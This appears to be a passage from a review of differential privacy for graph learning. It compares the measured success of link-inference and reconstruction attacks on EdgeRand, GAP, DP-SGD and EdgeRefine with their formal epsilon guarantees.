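Fu and Chen did not compare their attacks with the formal limit, but their results allow a rough estimate. At ε = 7, an observer's odds that a pair is linked can rise by a factor of up to about 1,100. If 200 of the 4,950 pairs in a group are linked, an observer who starts out 4% sure that a given pair is linked can become up to 98% sure. About 98% of the attacker's guesses against EdgeRand on Cora were right, so the real protection was no better than the guarantee.

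At the same ε, GAP leaked much less than its guarantee allows. On Cora, only about 3% of the influence attack's guesses were right, which is no better than chance. But the result depends on the attack. On Last.fm, the influence attack got about 8% of the links right against GAP, while a similarity attack got about 28%. The influence attack had been by far the stronger one without noise, so a company that tested only that attack would have seriously underestimated the leak.

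DP-SGD also seems to protect people better in practice than a large ε suggests. *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs* cites a 2024 study by Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr in which DP-SGD outperformed several newer defences even at high values of ε. But attack results are usually averages, while the differential privacy guarantee covers the worst case. If an attack always exposes the same link out of 200 and never finds the others, its average success rate is only 0.5%, even though the two people who share that link have no protection from it.

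Some failed attacks were weak. Ding and colleagues tried to reconstruct the original graph from EdgeRefine's output and treated a relative error above 1 as a sign of strong protection. On Cora, the error was almost 2. By the same measure, an attacker who guessed that the graph had no links would have scored about 0.5. The reconstruction made about four times as many mistakes as that guess, so its failure is little evidence of privacy. The attack also used the refined graph, although the server receives the full noisy one, which contains more information.

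Although a failed attack therefore cannot confirm a stated ε, a successful one can disprove it. For example, rounding the noisy film ratings of Guo and colleagues disproves the ε stated for them.
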